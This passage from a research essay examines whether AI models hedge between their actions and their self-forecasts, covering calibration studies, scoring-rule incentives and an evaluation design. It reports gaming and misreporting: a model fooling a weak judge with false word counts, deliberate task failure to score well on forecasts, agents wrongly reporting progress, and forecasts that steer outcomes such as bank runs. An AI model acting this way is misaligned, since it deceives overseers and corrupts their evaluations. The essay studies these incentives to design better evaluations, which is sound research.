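The financial agents overestimated their chances, as most models do when they forecast their own work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, measured this by asking each model after each run to forecast its score on hidden test cases. The model made the forecast in a separate call, after reading the instructions and the log of its work. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and by 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The prompt told the models that the hidden cases differed from the ones they had worked with and asked for the main risk, both of which should have lowered the forecasts.

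Forecasts made before the work starts can be less accurate when the tasks are harder. On the harder of the two benchmarks in *Blind Spots*, models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell by more, so the gap between forecast and actual success grew by two or three points.

It isn't always clear whether a model made its forecast before doing the task. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model that reasons privately can solve a short coding task before it states its chance of solving it, so they switched off reasoning for their short tasks. For longer tasks, which a model cannot finish by reasoning alone, they left it on for some models and asked for a new forecast after every step. Only one of ten models, GPT-4o, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident.

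*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that agents acting in a physical or simulated environment also rarely revise their forecasts. The eight models changed their forecast of the final outcome between consecutive reports only 12.5% of the time. About 91% of the unchanged forecasts predicted that the agent would meet every requirement. When an agent wrongly reported progress, its confidence still tended to rise.

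Some recent models err in the other direction. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed experiments and forecast whether a result they had specified in advance would occur. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 stated probabilities that were too low, while Muse Spark 1.3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) stated probabilities that were too high. Hedging against failure would produce low forecasts, but so would general caution, and this comparison cannot distinguish between them.

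*rTaste* also compared these agents with an outside reader, a model that saw only the original research paper and the agents' written plans. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, differed by 0.006, which could easily be due to chance. The average forecast of six such readers was more accurate than the agent's own, scoring 0.179 compared with 0.192. Separating the predictor from the actor did not measurably reduce accuracy here, even though the actor had seen more. As with Haruvy and colleagues' traders and observers, similar accuracy does not rule out hedging.

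Agents are also pessimistic about how long they will take. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 63%. People usually underestimate how long they will take. The researchers compared each forecast with a separate run, so an agent could not make its forecast come true by working more slowly. It could do so if an evaluator asked for the forecast and then timed the same run.

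The same agent can therefore overestimate both its chance of success and the time a task will take. A tendency to insure against bad outcomes would not produce both errors, because it would lower forecasts of success, and most of those forecasts are too high.

### Forecasting and betting on outside events

Agents also forecast events that they cannot influence, where they cannot fail on purpose. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past world events and lets agents update their predictions as news arrives. Of the models tested, GPT 5.5 most often ranked the right answer first. It still gave a probability of at least 50% to 27% of its wrong final answers, and at least 75% to 9% of them. GLM 5.1 gave at least 50% to only 4% of its wrong final answers, but it rarely updated its forecasts and predicted poorly.

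Agents in *FutureSim* sometimes treated their own earlier explanations as established facts, then made overconfident mistakes. When the researchers started different agents from the same poor predictions, the agents stayed too close to those predictions. Leaving an old forecast in an agent's context may therefore affect the agent's later forecasts, and perhaps its actions.

*FutureSim*'s agents forecast but did not trade. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study, models bet a fictional currency on their answers. Betting raised accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. But bet size did track accuracy, with models right about 99% of the time when they bet at least 40,000 coins and much less often when they bet very little.

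The pilot study presents bet size as a way to learn a model's confidence without asking for a probability. Removing that second task means the model can't hedge between the two. But bet size also depends on how much risk the model will accept, so a cautious model can bet little even when it is fairly sure. The method is more reliable for ranking one model's answers by confidence than for comparing different models.

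### The comparison that these studies do not make

A direct test of hedging would score a model on both its action and its stated belief in one group of runs, and on only one of the two in another group. None of these studies includes such a test, though one may exist elsewhere. The table shows what the model was told about scores or payoffs in each study.

| Study | Belief and action in the same context? | Payoff or goal for the action | Score for the belief |
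|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | No | None in the standard prompt | Only in one variant |
| Smolin and Wilder | No | In the bets and error costs | None |
| Okcu and colleagues | No | Reach the goal | None mentioned |
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Not specified | Maximise money or its logarithm | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Points and penalties | None |
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Yes | Win or lose $1 | None |

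Hathidara's training scheme comes closer, since it rewards both success and accurate confidence, but it is meant to improve calibration. To detect hedging, a researcher would have to compare the agent's actions and forecasts under this scheme with those of the same agent trained for success alone or for accurate confidence alone.

These studies leave open whether current models hedge, because many of the mismatches they found between what models said and what they did arose when the models had nothing to gain from a mismatch. An evaluator who finds a mismatch under joint scoring would have to subtract the mismatch that appears without joint scoring before attributing the rest to hedging.

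There is slightly more evidence on reactivity. In a third test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should change its answer more often when it is unsure. Pal and colleagues then asked three open models to add a percentage confidence to their first answer. This increased the models' consistency in the test by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so stating a belief may have changed what the models did next.

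That figure comes from estimating confidence by sampling the model's answers repeatedly. When Pal and colleagues read confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, the improvement was only 0.01. Telling the models to answer briefly, which has nothing to do with beliefs, also raised consistency by 0.10 on the sampling measure. Part of the effect may therefore come simply from changing the prompt.

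## What could lead a model to distort its predictions

People hedge because they want money and dislike risk. Nobody pays a model under test, so something other than money would have to motivate it. It might have learned caution from human writing or from training, and apply that caution to any points the prompt mentions. Its training might have rewarded hedging directly. Even without a dislike of risk, it might steer the outcome towards its forecast to raise its accuracy score.

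### Attitudes to risk in current models

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured the risk attitudes of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. In one test, a user asked the model whether to take a gamble or a sure payment. When the prize was $10, models often treated the question as arithmetic and recommended the option with the higher expected value. The most common score was the one a model would get by always doing this. Clear differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more.

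At those stakes, some models recommended the safer option. Given a choice between $30,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble but Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure payment. Claude's stated reason was that "expected value isn't the whole story for a one-shot decision".

Most evaluations award a few points at a time over many questions, so they resemble the $10 question more than the $10 million one. A model that maximises its average score has no reason to hedge in these evaluations, but it might behave differently if a single result decided something important. In the $10 and $10 million questions, the models were also advising a user about the user's money, and they may treat their own scores differently.

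A model does not have a single level of risk aversion that an evaluator could put into a formula. Fish and colleagues also gave the models survey questions about activities such as whitewater rafting. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice on real-life dilemmas would be, but its lottery choices did not. Most Anthropic models were relatively bold in the surveys but relatively cautious in the large lotteries.

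Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all 12 models they tested. Each model chose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation of the return and β measures risk aversion. Their estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). To see what this range means, compare a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10% with one that has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. The formula favours the riskier portfolio for any β below about 0.0045, so these two models would choose differently.

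The two studies may disagree about small stakes because they differed in how much the models reasoned before answering. Buchanan and Foster had the models answer without reasoning first, and an immediate answer about a portfolio may repeat the caution of ordinary financial advice. Most of the models in the lottery study reasoned before they answered, so they could work out the average.

A model that imitates people can also exaggerate their caution. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models demographic details about survey participants in four cities and asked the models to predict the participants' choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants had made.

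Training can also change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen values of the risk parameter β, one almost risk-neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. A developer could presumably cause a similar change by accident, for example by training a model on cautious advice.

### How models respond to an announced score

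Risk aversion would distort a model's predictions only if the points affected its answers, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Most models barely reacted to the squared-error score that Yamin and colleagues announced or to the penalties that Wang and colleagues set.

*I-CALM* (2026) shows that a model can respond to one announced payoff and ignore another. GPT-5 mini could answer factual questions or abstain, under four sets of payoffs.

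| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | 28.5% |

With a penalty of 100, the model should have answered only when its confidence exceeded 99.4%, yet its error rate hardly changed. It responded to the large reward for abstaining, but still answered some questions even though a correct answer earned 39 points less than abstaining. Hedging requires recognizing that a loss on one task would coincide with a gain on another, and a model that barely responds to a 100-point penalty seems unlikely to do that.

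Describing a payment in the prompt may have little effect on how consistently a model chooses. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how closely a set of choices matches those that would maximise a single utility function, with 1 as the highest possible score. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score by only 0.004. But multiplying the stakes by up to 1,000 made a Qwen model's choices substantially less consistent, so higher stakes can make choices noisier as well as strengthen the incentive.

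Scoring can matter more when it is part of the task. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models played a game in which they judged how reliable a reporter was, and sometimes declined to judge. Written warnings did little good, but a rule change helped. Under the new rules, the program scored each stated reliability with the quadratic rule and then revealed whether the report was true. This changed how often the model Luna declined, while Opus declined about as often as before. The feedback could explain Luna's change as much as the score does.

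None of these prompts gave a model a chance to hedge. The results show that models respond weakly and selectively to payoffs they only read about, which makes it less likely that a prompt alone would lead a model to hedge but doesn't rule it out.

### A pass mark gives a model a reason to hedge

During reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model's weights to raise its average reward. If the reward is the sum of a task score T and an accuracy score S, its average is

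E[T + S] = E[T] + E[S].

When the model cannot influence the event, its action affects only the first term and its stated belief affects only the second, so training pushes each towards its own best value. Like a risk-neutral person, a model that maximises a plain sum of the two terms gains nothing by hedging.

A pass mark can give a model a reason to distort its predictions. Suppose a model plays the coordination game, where the other player chooses A with probability 0.6. The model earns one point for matching the other player's action and one for guessing it correctly.

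| Own choice and guess | Average points | Chance of at least 1 point | Chance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1.2 | 60% | 60% |
| One A and one B | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| B and B | 0.8 | 40% | 40% |

If the developer rewards the model only for passing, and one point is enough to pass, consistent choices pass 60% of the time, while the hedge always passes. A second point is worth nothing to the model, so it behaves like an extremely cautious person even if it does not dislike risk and only maximises its average reward. If passing takes two points, the hedge always fails.

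The same applies to longer tests. Over ten rounds with a pass mark of 10 points out of 20, a model that hedges every time is certain to pass, while one that always chooses consistently passes about 83% of the time. If the pass mark is 12, a model that always hedges is certain to fail, while one that always chooses consistently passes about 63% of the time. But a model that can see its running total might choose consistently at first and hedge later. If it has 8 points after six rounds, hedging in the last four guarantees the 4 points it needs, whereas continuing to choose consistently would give it about an 82% chance of passing.

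A threshold on the forecast itself instead gives an agent a reason to inflate its confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers agents that need approval to act, where approval depends on the confidence they report. Under a proper scoring rule alone, these agents would do best to report their true beliefs. But under the quadratic rule, for example, an agent that believes it has a 70% chance of success loses only 0.01 on average by reporting 80%. If approval requires 80% and is worth more than 0.01 to the agent, it does best to report 80%.

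Agents usually overestimate their own success, so gates are a more plausible explanation than hedging. However, most of the studies that measured these errors did not announce any gate. A model could have learned to overestimate its success during training, if confident answers won approval.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q that the answer was right. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

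Y − (q − Y)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The best report is q = p, and an honest report earns p² on average, which rises with p. Damani and colleagues use this to prove that the reward favours giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting confidence in it honestly. They also show that the accuracy score has to be bounded. With the logarithmic score, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average for an honest report. It could earn zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

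The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The other tasks are six datasets not used in training.

| Training reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
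|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

An error of 0.03 leaves little room for systematic hedging on the trained task, as one would expect from a plain sum. The error of 0.21 on the other tasks leaves more room, and this measure does not show whether confidence was too high or too low. Training for correctness alone left the model overconfident and worsened its calibration on other tasks. This common training reward can therefore distort stated confidence even when the model has no accuracy score to hedge with.

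The proof concerns average reward, so it does not hold for every use of the same formula. A model that is 70% sure and says so receives 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If it reports zero confidence, it receives zero either way. Suppose a developer discarded every run with a negative reward and trained the model on the rest. The developer would keep 70% of the honest runs and all of the runs with zero confidence, so training would favor reporting zero confidence to avoid a negative reward.

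Smaller details can also make a proper scoring rule reward dishonest forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training models to forecast events, includes a version of the logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If an event has a 0.05% chance, an honest forecast loses 0.0040 on average, while a forecast of zero loses only 0.0035. A forecast of zero scores better than an honest one whenever the true chance is above zero but below about 0.27%. The distortion is tiny, and the quadratic score avoids it, but a model can have a reason to misreport its forecast even without a stake in the outcome.

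### Rewarding honesty separately

Developers can also separate the two rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers and then, on request, writes a second output called a confession. There, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed and reports whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

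Scoring the answer and the confession separately removes the reason to hedge between them. Points from the confession cannot make up for a poor answer, even if the developer sets a pass mark for the answer. Paying people for one randomly chosen task has a similar effect, but each task then has only a chance of counting, whereas the model's answer and confession always both count.

In evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

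Another experiment used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write a letter with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. But its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted almost every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare chances of success to explain why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader earns more reward. The model might also have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie in its confession, but it can easily show how it cheated, and an honest confession earns more than the lie if it convinces the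 judge more than half the time.

Barak and colleagues found that training improved honesty in most of their evaluations but seemed to reduce it in one where the prompt said that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. That condition resembles an outside stake, which a separate honesty reward would not remove. But when they read the transcripts, they found mostly borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%.

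Unlike a confession, which describes an existing answer, a forecast usually comes before the action it predicts. Rewarding the forecast and the action separately would stop training from shaping the action to suit the forecast, but the same network produces both, so a habit learned in one could still spread to the other. OpenAI calls its work on confessions a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

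### Steering the outcome towards the forecast

A predictor who can influence an event can also score well by making it easier to predict. For instance, a trader who has bet on a terrorist attack profits if one occurs. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies how to reward predictions without encouraging such interference.

A model that forecasts a project's success can have an incentive to sabotage it, just as it can to fail a quiz question on purpose, because the quadratic rule rewards certain failure as much as certain success. If the person asking wants the project to succeed, adding one point for success makes the average reward for an honest forecast 1 + p², where p is the chance of success. This reward always rises with p, so the model no longer gains from sabotage.

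Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never rewards actions that harm the person who asked for the prediction, and they work out which proper scoring rules have this property. They find that with n predictors, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost on the order of n times as much as one that is not. This is probably because each predictor needs a personal share in the good outcome. The extra cost matters less to an evaluator who awards points, which cost nothing to give.

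The extra point for success prevents steering, but it also gives the predictor a stake in the event, so a risk-averse predictor has a reason to hedge. A model trained on a plain sum of rewards does not have this reason, since it is not risk-averse about points.

There is some evidence that training can lead a model to fail on purpose because failure is easy to predict. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results for Qwen 3 (4B) after training on mathematics problems with several rewards. Under the reward labelled "Brier Score", the model solved fewer than 2% of the problems on the subsets of easier and harder questions with available figures, and it forecast its failures accurately, with an average squared error below 0.005. If the reward scored only the forecasts, as the label suggests, these are the results we would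 expect from deliberate failure. But a model that had stopped producing usable answers would give the same figures.

An agent can steer towards predictable outcomes in ways that are much less obvious than failing a task. For example, an agent might choose between a risky plan, which has a 60% chance of earning a full point and otherwise earns nothing, and a safe plan, which always earns half a point. The evaluator also asks the agent to forecast whether it will earn the full point, and adds the forecast's quadratic score to the task score. With honest forecasts, the risky plan earns an average of 0.60 on the task and 0.76 on the forecast, for a total of 1.36. The safe plan earns 0.50 and 1, for a total of 1.50. An agent that maximises its average total therefore chooses the safe plan and forecasts honestly. An observer might conclude that the agent dislikes risk, when it actually chose the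 safe plan because its outcome is easier to predict.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the same concern about systems that both propose actions and predict their results. Training them for accuracy would teach them to propose actions whose results are easy to predict instead of actions the developers want. The paper proposes having several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus the other's. If both have the same information, making the outcome more predictable raises their scores equally, so neither gains.

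### Forecasts that change events by being announced

A predictor who takes no action can still steer the outcome if other people read the forecast. The usual theory excludes this by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, in his early work on scoring rules.

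Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast q that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance of a run is then

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

A forecast q is honest if it is still correct after publication, so that f(q) = q, where f(q) is the chance of a bank run once q is published. The honest forecasts here are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.91 on average, so the system has no incentive to choose 10%, which leaves the bank safer. The system gets its highest average score, 0.946, by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is not honest, because the actual chance becomes 94.6%.

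Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the best-scoring forecast is not honest, and that under fairly mild conditions honest forecasts almost never score best. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules that make the error as small as they like, but they prove that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022) had also shown, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that proper rules can reward manipulation, and had constructed a simple class of rules for two-outcome events that do not reward it.

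Whether a model learns to steer outcomes with its forecasts depends on how developers train it. Oesterheld and colleagues find that some methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. One such method is to repeatedly update a predictor on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts. This update treats the outcomes as given, so it doesn't reward the predictor for changing them. Reinforcement learning on the score does, because a forecast that makes the event more predictable earns more reward.

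An agent that reads its own forecast before acting is like the bank's customers. If a low forecast makes the agent give up sooner, the forecast helps cause the failure it predicts. Training could then reward pessimism even if the forecast's score never directly shaped the action.

### Noise that looks like hedging

One can accept this theory and still doubt that any current model hedges. Models give inconsistent answers for many reasons, and some of these inconsistencies would look like hedging.

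The order in which options are listed can distort a model's predictions. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models a choice between two identical portfolios. Nine scored below 0.1 on an index that approaches 1 as position stops mattering, and most of the models with public weights favoured the option listed first. In the coordination game, such a model might choose A because the action question lists A first, then guess B because the next question lists B first. An evaluator would record these answers as a perfect hedge, even though the list order produced them. The study found this effect when the options were equally good, and a player also has the strongest reason to hedge when it thinks A and B are about equally likely.

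Adding an irrelevant third portfolio, plainly worse than one of the original two, also changed how strongly every model preferred one of those two over the other. The models still ranked portfolios fairly consistently.

Some models are too erratic for a risk attitude to describe them well. Fish and colleagues excluded 25 of their 54 models for failing lenient tests of competence or consistency. Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities often contradict one another even when no action is involved. They asked models for the chance that a patient had a condition, then for the chance given each possible value of another fact, such as a patient attribute. The first number should equal the average of the others, weighted by how likely each value is. Across the datasets, the gap between the first number and this average was usually much larger for these models than for a simple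 statistical model.

The sceptical case is persuasive for models that only read about a score in a prompt, since they respond unevenly to announced payoffs. It is weaker for models whose training has rewarded forecasts and actions together, because training can build in a response to rewards that the prompt never mentions. Fish and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent risk preferences, so mismatches caused by noise should become rarer as models improve. Hedging could become more common, because it takes some skill.

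## Designing an evaluation that asks for predictions and lets the agent act

An experimenter can ask a person for a prediction or let her act undisturbed, but can't do both with the same person in the same situation. If an observer predicts instead, the experimenter doesn't learn what the actor believed. With an AI model, an evaluator can do both by copying the model along with everything it has seen so far, then asking one copy for a prediction and letting the other act. The evaluator can also rerun the model from the same point under a different scoring rule.

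### Asking a copy of the agent

For a single question, a fresh context is enough. In a long task, the agent's belief depends on what it has already read and done, so the copy has to include all of that. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, the evaluator decides when to ask, for example after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the allowed steps.
2. At each of these points, she saves the conversation, the agent's memory and files, and the state of any program it is using.
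3. She loads the saved state into a copy, adds the question and records the answer.
4. She deletes the copy and anything it wrote. The original agent continues and never sees the question.
5. When the original finishes, she compares the forecast with the result.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, used this method on agents whose search tool had stopped returning anything useful. At each step they asked one copy of the agent whether the last search result was useful, and another how likely the agent was to succeed if it kept searching and if it answered immediately. The copies recognised 97% to 100% of the useless results, but most of the agents kept searching anyway. At 595 points, Llama 3.1 8B forecast a better chance of success from answering immediately, but the agent did so at only 32 of them.

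In another condition, Zhang and colleagues wrote each judgment into the agent's conversation, along with a running count of useless results and a request to consider whether to continue. Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate rose from 19% to 36%, while the rates of the two other models tested this way changed by about two points or less. The count and the request may have mattered more than the judgment, but the result shows why an evaluator should keep such questions out of the original conversation.

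One added sentence can change what an agent does next. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped models just before they finished reasoning and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The models then chose whether to answer or call a tool. They called tools more often after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points in nine smaller models and by 53 to 70 points in two larger ones. The researchers wrote these sentences, so a model might react differently to a belief it had stated itself.

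Asking for a belief may have less effect on answers to ordinary questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts with and without a request for confidence on eight tasks and found no change in accuracy. An evaluator should therefore measure reactivity in the kind of decision she is studying.

If the agent has changed its environment, the evaluation needs to copy that environment as well as the conversation. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which compares alternative decisions by an agent, restores the same environment, conversation and tools before trying each one. Copying can also take little computation. In *Second Thought* (2026), copies of an agent reuse the stored calculations for the text they share, so most of the extra computation goes into the new text.

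An evaluator cannot copy a live website along with the agent working on it. The original agent and its copy share the site, so the copy should answer without using tools that could change the site. Some companies also summarise or encrypt their models' reasoning, and an evaluator who can't save it may be unable to recreate the state that led to the agent's next action.

A single run shows only whether the agent succeeded that time. To estimate its chance of success, the evaluator can run several continuations from the same saved state. If 4 out of 10 succeed, the estimate is 40% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the evaluator still needs many saved states to judge whether the forecasts are accurate. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) comes close to this design. It saves an agent's history, asks for the chance of success with and without further searching, then runs both options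 from that history. It also stores search results, so repeating a search returns the same evidence.

### Four versions of the same task

An evaluator who only wants forecasts that cannot affect the agent's actions can stop there. To find out whether a model hedges, she also has to give it an opportunity to hedge. She can do this by running each item in four ways, known as arms:

| Arm | What the model does | What earns points |
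|---|---|---|
| Act only | Acts | The action |
| Predict only | States a belief | The accuracy of the belief |
| Both scored | Does both in one context | The action and the belief, added together |
| One scored at random | Does both in one context | One of the two, drawn afterwards and worth double |

In a long task, all four arms can start from the same saved state. The evaluator can double the points in the last arm to keep the average reward for each task the same, as Blanco and colleagues did with money. The two arms that include both questions should present them in the same order, because a model that predicts first may act on its forecast, while one that acts first may adjust its forecast to fit its action. The evaluator can use each order for half of the items and check whether the order affects the results.

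| Comparison | What to compare | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One scored at random and act only | Actions | Reactivity |
| Both scored and one scored at random | Actions and stated beliefs | Hedging |
| One scored at random and predict only | Stated beliefs | Having to act changes the forecast |
| Both scored and act only | Actions | Reactivity and hedging together |

The comparison for reactivity works best when the agent cannot influence the event. If it can, the evaluator could mistake deliberate failure for reactivity, because the random draw does not remove the incentive to fail on purpose. Any interruption might also change what the agent does. To check for this, the evaluator can add a version of the act-only arm with an unrelated question of similar length, as Saxena and Upadhyay did when they included a neutral sentence among their controls.

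The comparison for hedging can miss hedging that a model learned in training, such as lowering its forecasts whenever it has something to lose, whatever the prompt says about scoring. Such a model would give the same forecasts in both of the arms that combine the tasks. Its forecasts would still be lower than in the predict-only arm, but a tendency to bring forecasts into line with actions could also change them. Hiding the agent's action before asking for the forecast would help separate these explanations. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) used a similar method, comparing cases where a model could see its earlier answer with cases where it could not.

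None of the four comparisons can detect a distortion that affects every arm equally. If a model always overstates its chances by 20 points, for example, only comparing its predictions with the actual results would reveal the error.

### How many items to test

An evaluator usually chooses a sample large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If δ is the smallest shift in the average stated belief that she wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the stated beliefs, the number of items needed in each arm is

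n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

With σ = 0.25, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points takes about 390 items per arm. Halving the shift to 2.5 points raises the number to about 1,570.

For a difference between two percentages, p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the formula is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference as large as the one in the Copenhagen game (32.5% against about 16%) takes about 105 items per arm. With groups of 40 and 74, Blanco and colleagues had only about an even chance of detecting it.

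These formulas assume that each arm uses different items. But a model can be given the same items in every arm, because the earlier rounds can be left out of its context, whereas a person who played the same game four times would remember them. Reusing items removes much of the variation caused by differences in item difficulty. If the stated beliefs in two arms have a correlation of ρ across items, the number of items needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.8, about 80 items would be enough to detect the 5-point shift.

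Running each item several times also helps, but usually less than adding items. Suppose random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the true effect of the scoring rule varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.10. Detecting an average effect of 0.05 would take about 95 items with one run per arm, or 44 items with five runs per arm, which is more than twice as many runs in total. A 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that can separate these sources of variation.

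A comparison with too few items may not answer the main question. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks to compare forecasts made before and after an agent's work. They measured how often a successful run received a higher forecast than an unsuccessful one. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this was 62% for forecasts made beforehand (95% interval 50% to 75%) and 58% for those made afterwards (46% to 70%). Forecasts made beforehand also did better for the other two models, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

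An evaluator who tests several comparisons needs a larger sample to keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%. A simple correction for three comparisons raises the requirement from 390 items per arm to about 525. She also needs enough items to interpret a result of no difference. With 390 separate items per arm, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be consistent with a small amount of hedging.

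### An example with invented data

Suppose an agent runs a market stall and must choose its stock for the next day. Ice cream earns 1 point if the day stays dry and nothing if it rains, while bread earns 0.6 points in any weather. The agent sees the evening's weather readings and, in three of the arms, states the probability that the day will be dry. The quadratic rule gives up to 1 point for accuracy. The evaluator runs 400 days through every arm, and 70% of the days are dry. The results below are invented.

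| Arm | Days with ice cream | Average stated chance of a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Act only | 61% | Not asked |
| Predict only | No action | 67% |
| Both scored | 68% | 60% |
| One scored at random | 67% | 66% |

Before comparing the arms, the evaluator checks whether points affect the agent's choices. When she raises the points for bread to 0.8 in the act-only arm, the agent stocks ice cream on only 35% of days, so it responds to points for its action.

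She then averages the daily differences between two arms. For the stated probabilities, these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, so their average has a standard error of 20/√400, or 1 point. For stock choices, she counts the days on which the agent chose differently in the two arms. Between the act-only and random arms, it switched to ice cream on 44 days and to bread on 20, a net change of 24 days, or 6 points.

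| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream: one scored at random minus act only | +6 points | +2 to +10 |
| Ice cream: both scored minus one scored at random | +1 point | −3 to +5 |
| Stated chance: both scored minus one scored at random | −6 points | −8 to −4 |
| Stated chance: one scored at random minus predict only | −1 point | −3 to +1 |

Asking the agent for a forecast made it stock ice cream more often. The agent cannot influence the weather, so it was not trying to make its forecast come true. Scoring the forecast and the stocking decision together lowered the probability it gave to a dry day, as hedging would. An agent that has stocked ice cream gains if the day is dry, and a lower forecast scores better if it rains.

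If this is hedging, the forecasts should fall only on days when the agent has something at stake. The evaluator can test this by grouping the days by what the agent chose in the act-only arm, rather than by what it chose in each arm, because the scoring may have changed which days it chose ice cream. On the 244 days when it chose ice cream in the act-only arm, scoring both tasks lowered the forecast by 9 points. On the 156 days when it chose bread, the forecast fell by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

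As a final check, she reverses the stake. The agent now chooses between umbrellas, which earn 1 point only if it rains, and bread, which earns 0.2 points in any weather. This time, scoring both tasks raises the stated chance of a dry day by 5 percentage points. General caution, or a reaction to the longer instructions, would probably have moved the forecasts in the same direction both times. She concludes that this agent hedges through its forecasts, but she has no clear evidence that it also hedges through its choice of stock.

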